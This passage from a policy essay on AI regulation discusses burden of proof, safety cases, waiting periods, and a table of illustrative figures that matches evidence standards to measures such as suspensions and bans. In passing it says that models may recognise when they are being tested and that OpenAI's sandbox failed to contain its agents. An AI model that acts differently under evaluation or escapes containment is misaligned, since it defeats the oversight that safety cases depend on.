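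Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the bill about overriding state laws. In early November the bill was still a private draft, one of several proposals before Congress. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter approach in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

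Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes, in Japanese, five principles for regulation proposed by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Officials could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to society, and federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. The summary does not include the word "imminent" or the figure of 50 casualties. The "unacceptable risk" test is closer to a standard that could be met in time, although "unacceptable" is vague, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the proposals only "an early outline". Representative Greg Casar said they were not enough and repeated his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

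### Making developers show that a model is safe

Under the standards above, the government usually has to supply the evidence of danger. Drug law instead requires the company to supply evidence of safety. Thalidomide, a drug used for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies before manufacturers withdrew it in the early 1960s. An American company applied to sell it in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the Food and Drug Administration reviewer, kept replying that the company's evidence of safety was inadequate. She had no proof that thalidomide harmed unborn children, but because the company had to satisfy her, the drug never went on general sale in the United States. Some American babies were still harmed, because doctors had given out samples for testing.

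In some industries, companies meet this burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of British nuclear sites have to write one and keep it up to date, and the regulator can refuse permission for work if it finds the argument inadequate. American nuclear regulators similarly require reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

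Anthropic (2026) moved some way towards this in its June framework, under which developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency. One of Amodei's November principles goes further. Models above a certain level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and officials could stop the training or use of any that didn't.

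One objection to requiring evidence that a model is safe is that the rule could amount to a ban on every advanced model. Nobody can yet prove a model safe, because its behaviour is hard to predict and it may recognise when it is being tested. A reactor's designers understand the physics far better than AI developers understand their models, and a drug doesn't behave differently because it is in a trial.

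Nuclear and drug regulators don't require proof of safety. The Food and Drug Administration approves medicines that it knows will seriously harm some patients, if the benefits to others are large enough. A safety case has to cover only a stated use. In a 2024 paper on safety cases for AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of argument a developer could make, including that a model can't do the dangerous thing at all, that outside controls would stop it, and that the model can be trusted despite being capable of harm. Arguments about controls don't require anyone to understand how the model works inside. But they depend on the controls working, and in July OpenAI's sandbox failed to contain its agents.

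Whether developers should bear the burden of proof also depends on what happens when they can't meet it. A drug that fails stays off the market, but under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that testing couldn't clear, such as Opus 4, could still be sold with stronger safeguards. Putting the burden on developers is reasonable even when proof is impossible if failure only means adding safeguards, but it is much harder to justify if every failure blocks the model.

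Companies can also write a safety case for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Past success was the same kind of weak test that misled NASA before the Challenger launch. An AI company under pressure to release a model could make the same mistake, so someone who doesn't profit from the release has to be able to reject its safety case. OpenAI judged for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough, and the evaluators in Anthropic's draft would not hold a licence that could be revoked.

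A waiting period is less demanding for everyone because nobody has to prove anything before it starts. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and that a regulator be able to extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and says it will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by then. The company still decides what counts as good enough, but researchers at least have time to look for problems in a model before it is used to improve the next one.

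### Matching the evidence to the measure

Suppose officials receive a warning about a model that would do $100 billion of harm if the warning is true and nobody acts. The table uses invented figures to show how the standard of evidence should change with the measure being considered. "Worth taking above" is the action threshold.

| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented if the warning is true | Can it be undone? | Worth taking above | Evidence that fits |
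|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reports | $5 million | $1 billion | Easily | 0.5% | A plausible account of how the harm could happen |
| Extra safeguards and a short pause in internal work | $200 million | $10 billion | Easily | 2% | "Cannot rule out", after a test that could have done so |
| Suspending one released model for a month | $500 million | $20 billion | Mostly | 2.5% | A foreseeable and material risk, with findings about this model and a hearing within days |
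| Withdrawing the model for good | $10 billion | $50 billion | With difficulty | 20% | A substantial risk that the developer has had a fair chance to disprove and hasn't |
| Banning all models as capable | $60 billion | $80 billion | With great difficulty | 75% | Clear and convincing evidence |

The one-month suspension has a low threshold because officials can end it when they learn more. The row is based on the assumptions that tests will settle the question within the month and that $20 billion of the harm would happen before the results arrive. If no tests are under way, the suspension is likely to last longer than a month, and officials should judge it by the standard for a permanent withdrawal.

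OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August fit the second row well. The June order against Fable 5 belongs in the third row, but it came without a hearing and with almost no published findings.

None of the measures in the table requires conclusive proof, but the thresholds depend heavily on the size of the loss. If the harm were ten times as large and each measure prevented the same share of it, the threshold for a ban would fall from 75 to 7.5 percent. Most supporters of Casar's ban on superintelligence think the loss would be far greater still, so they can reasonably act on much weaker evidence than their opponents require. Opponents can answer that if developers abroad continued their work, a ban might prevent only $40 billion of harm, which is less than it would cost.
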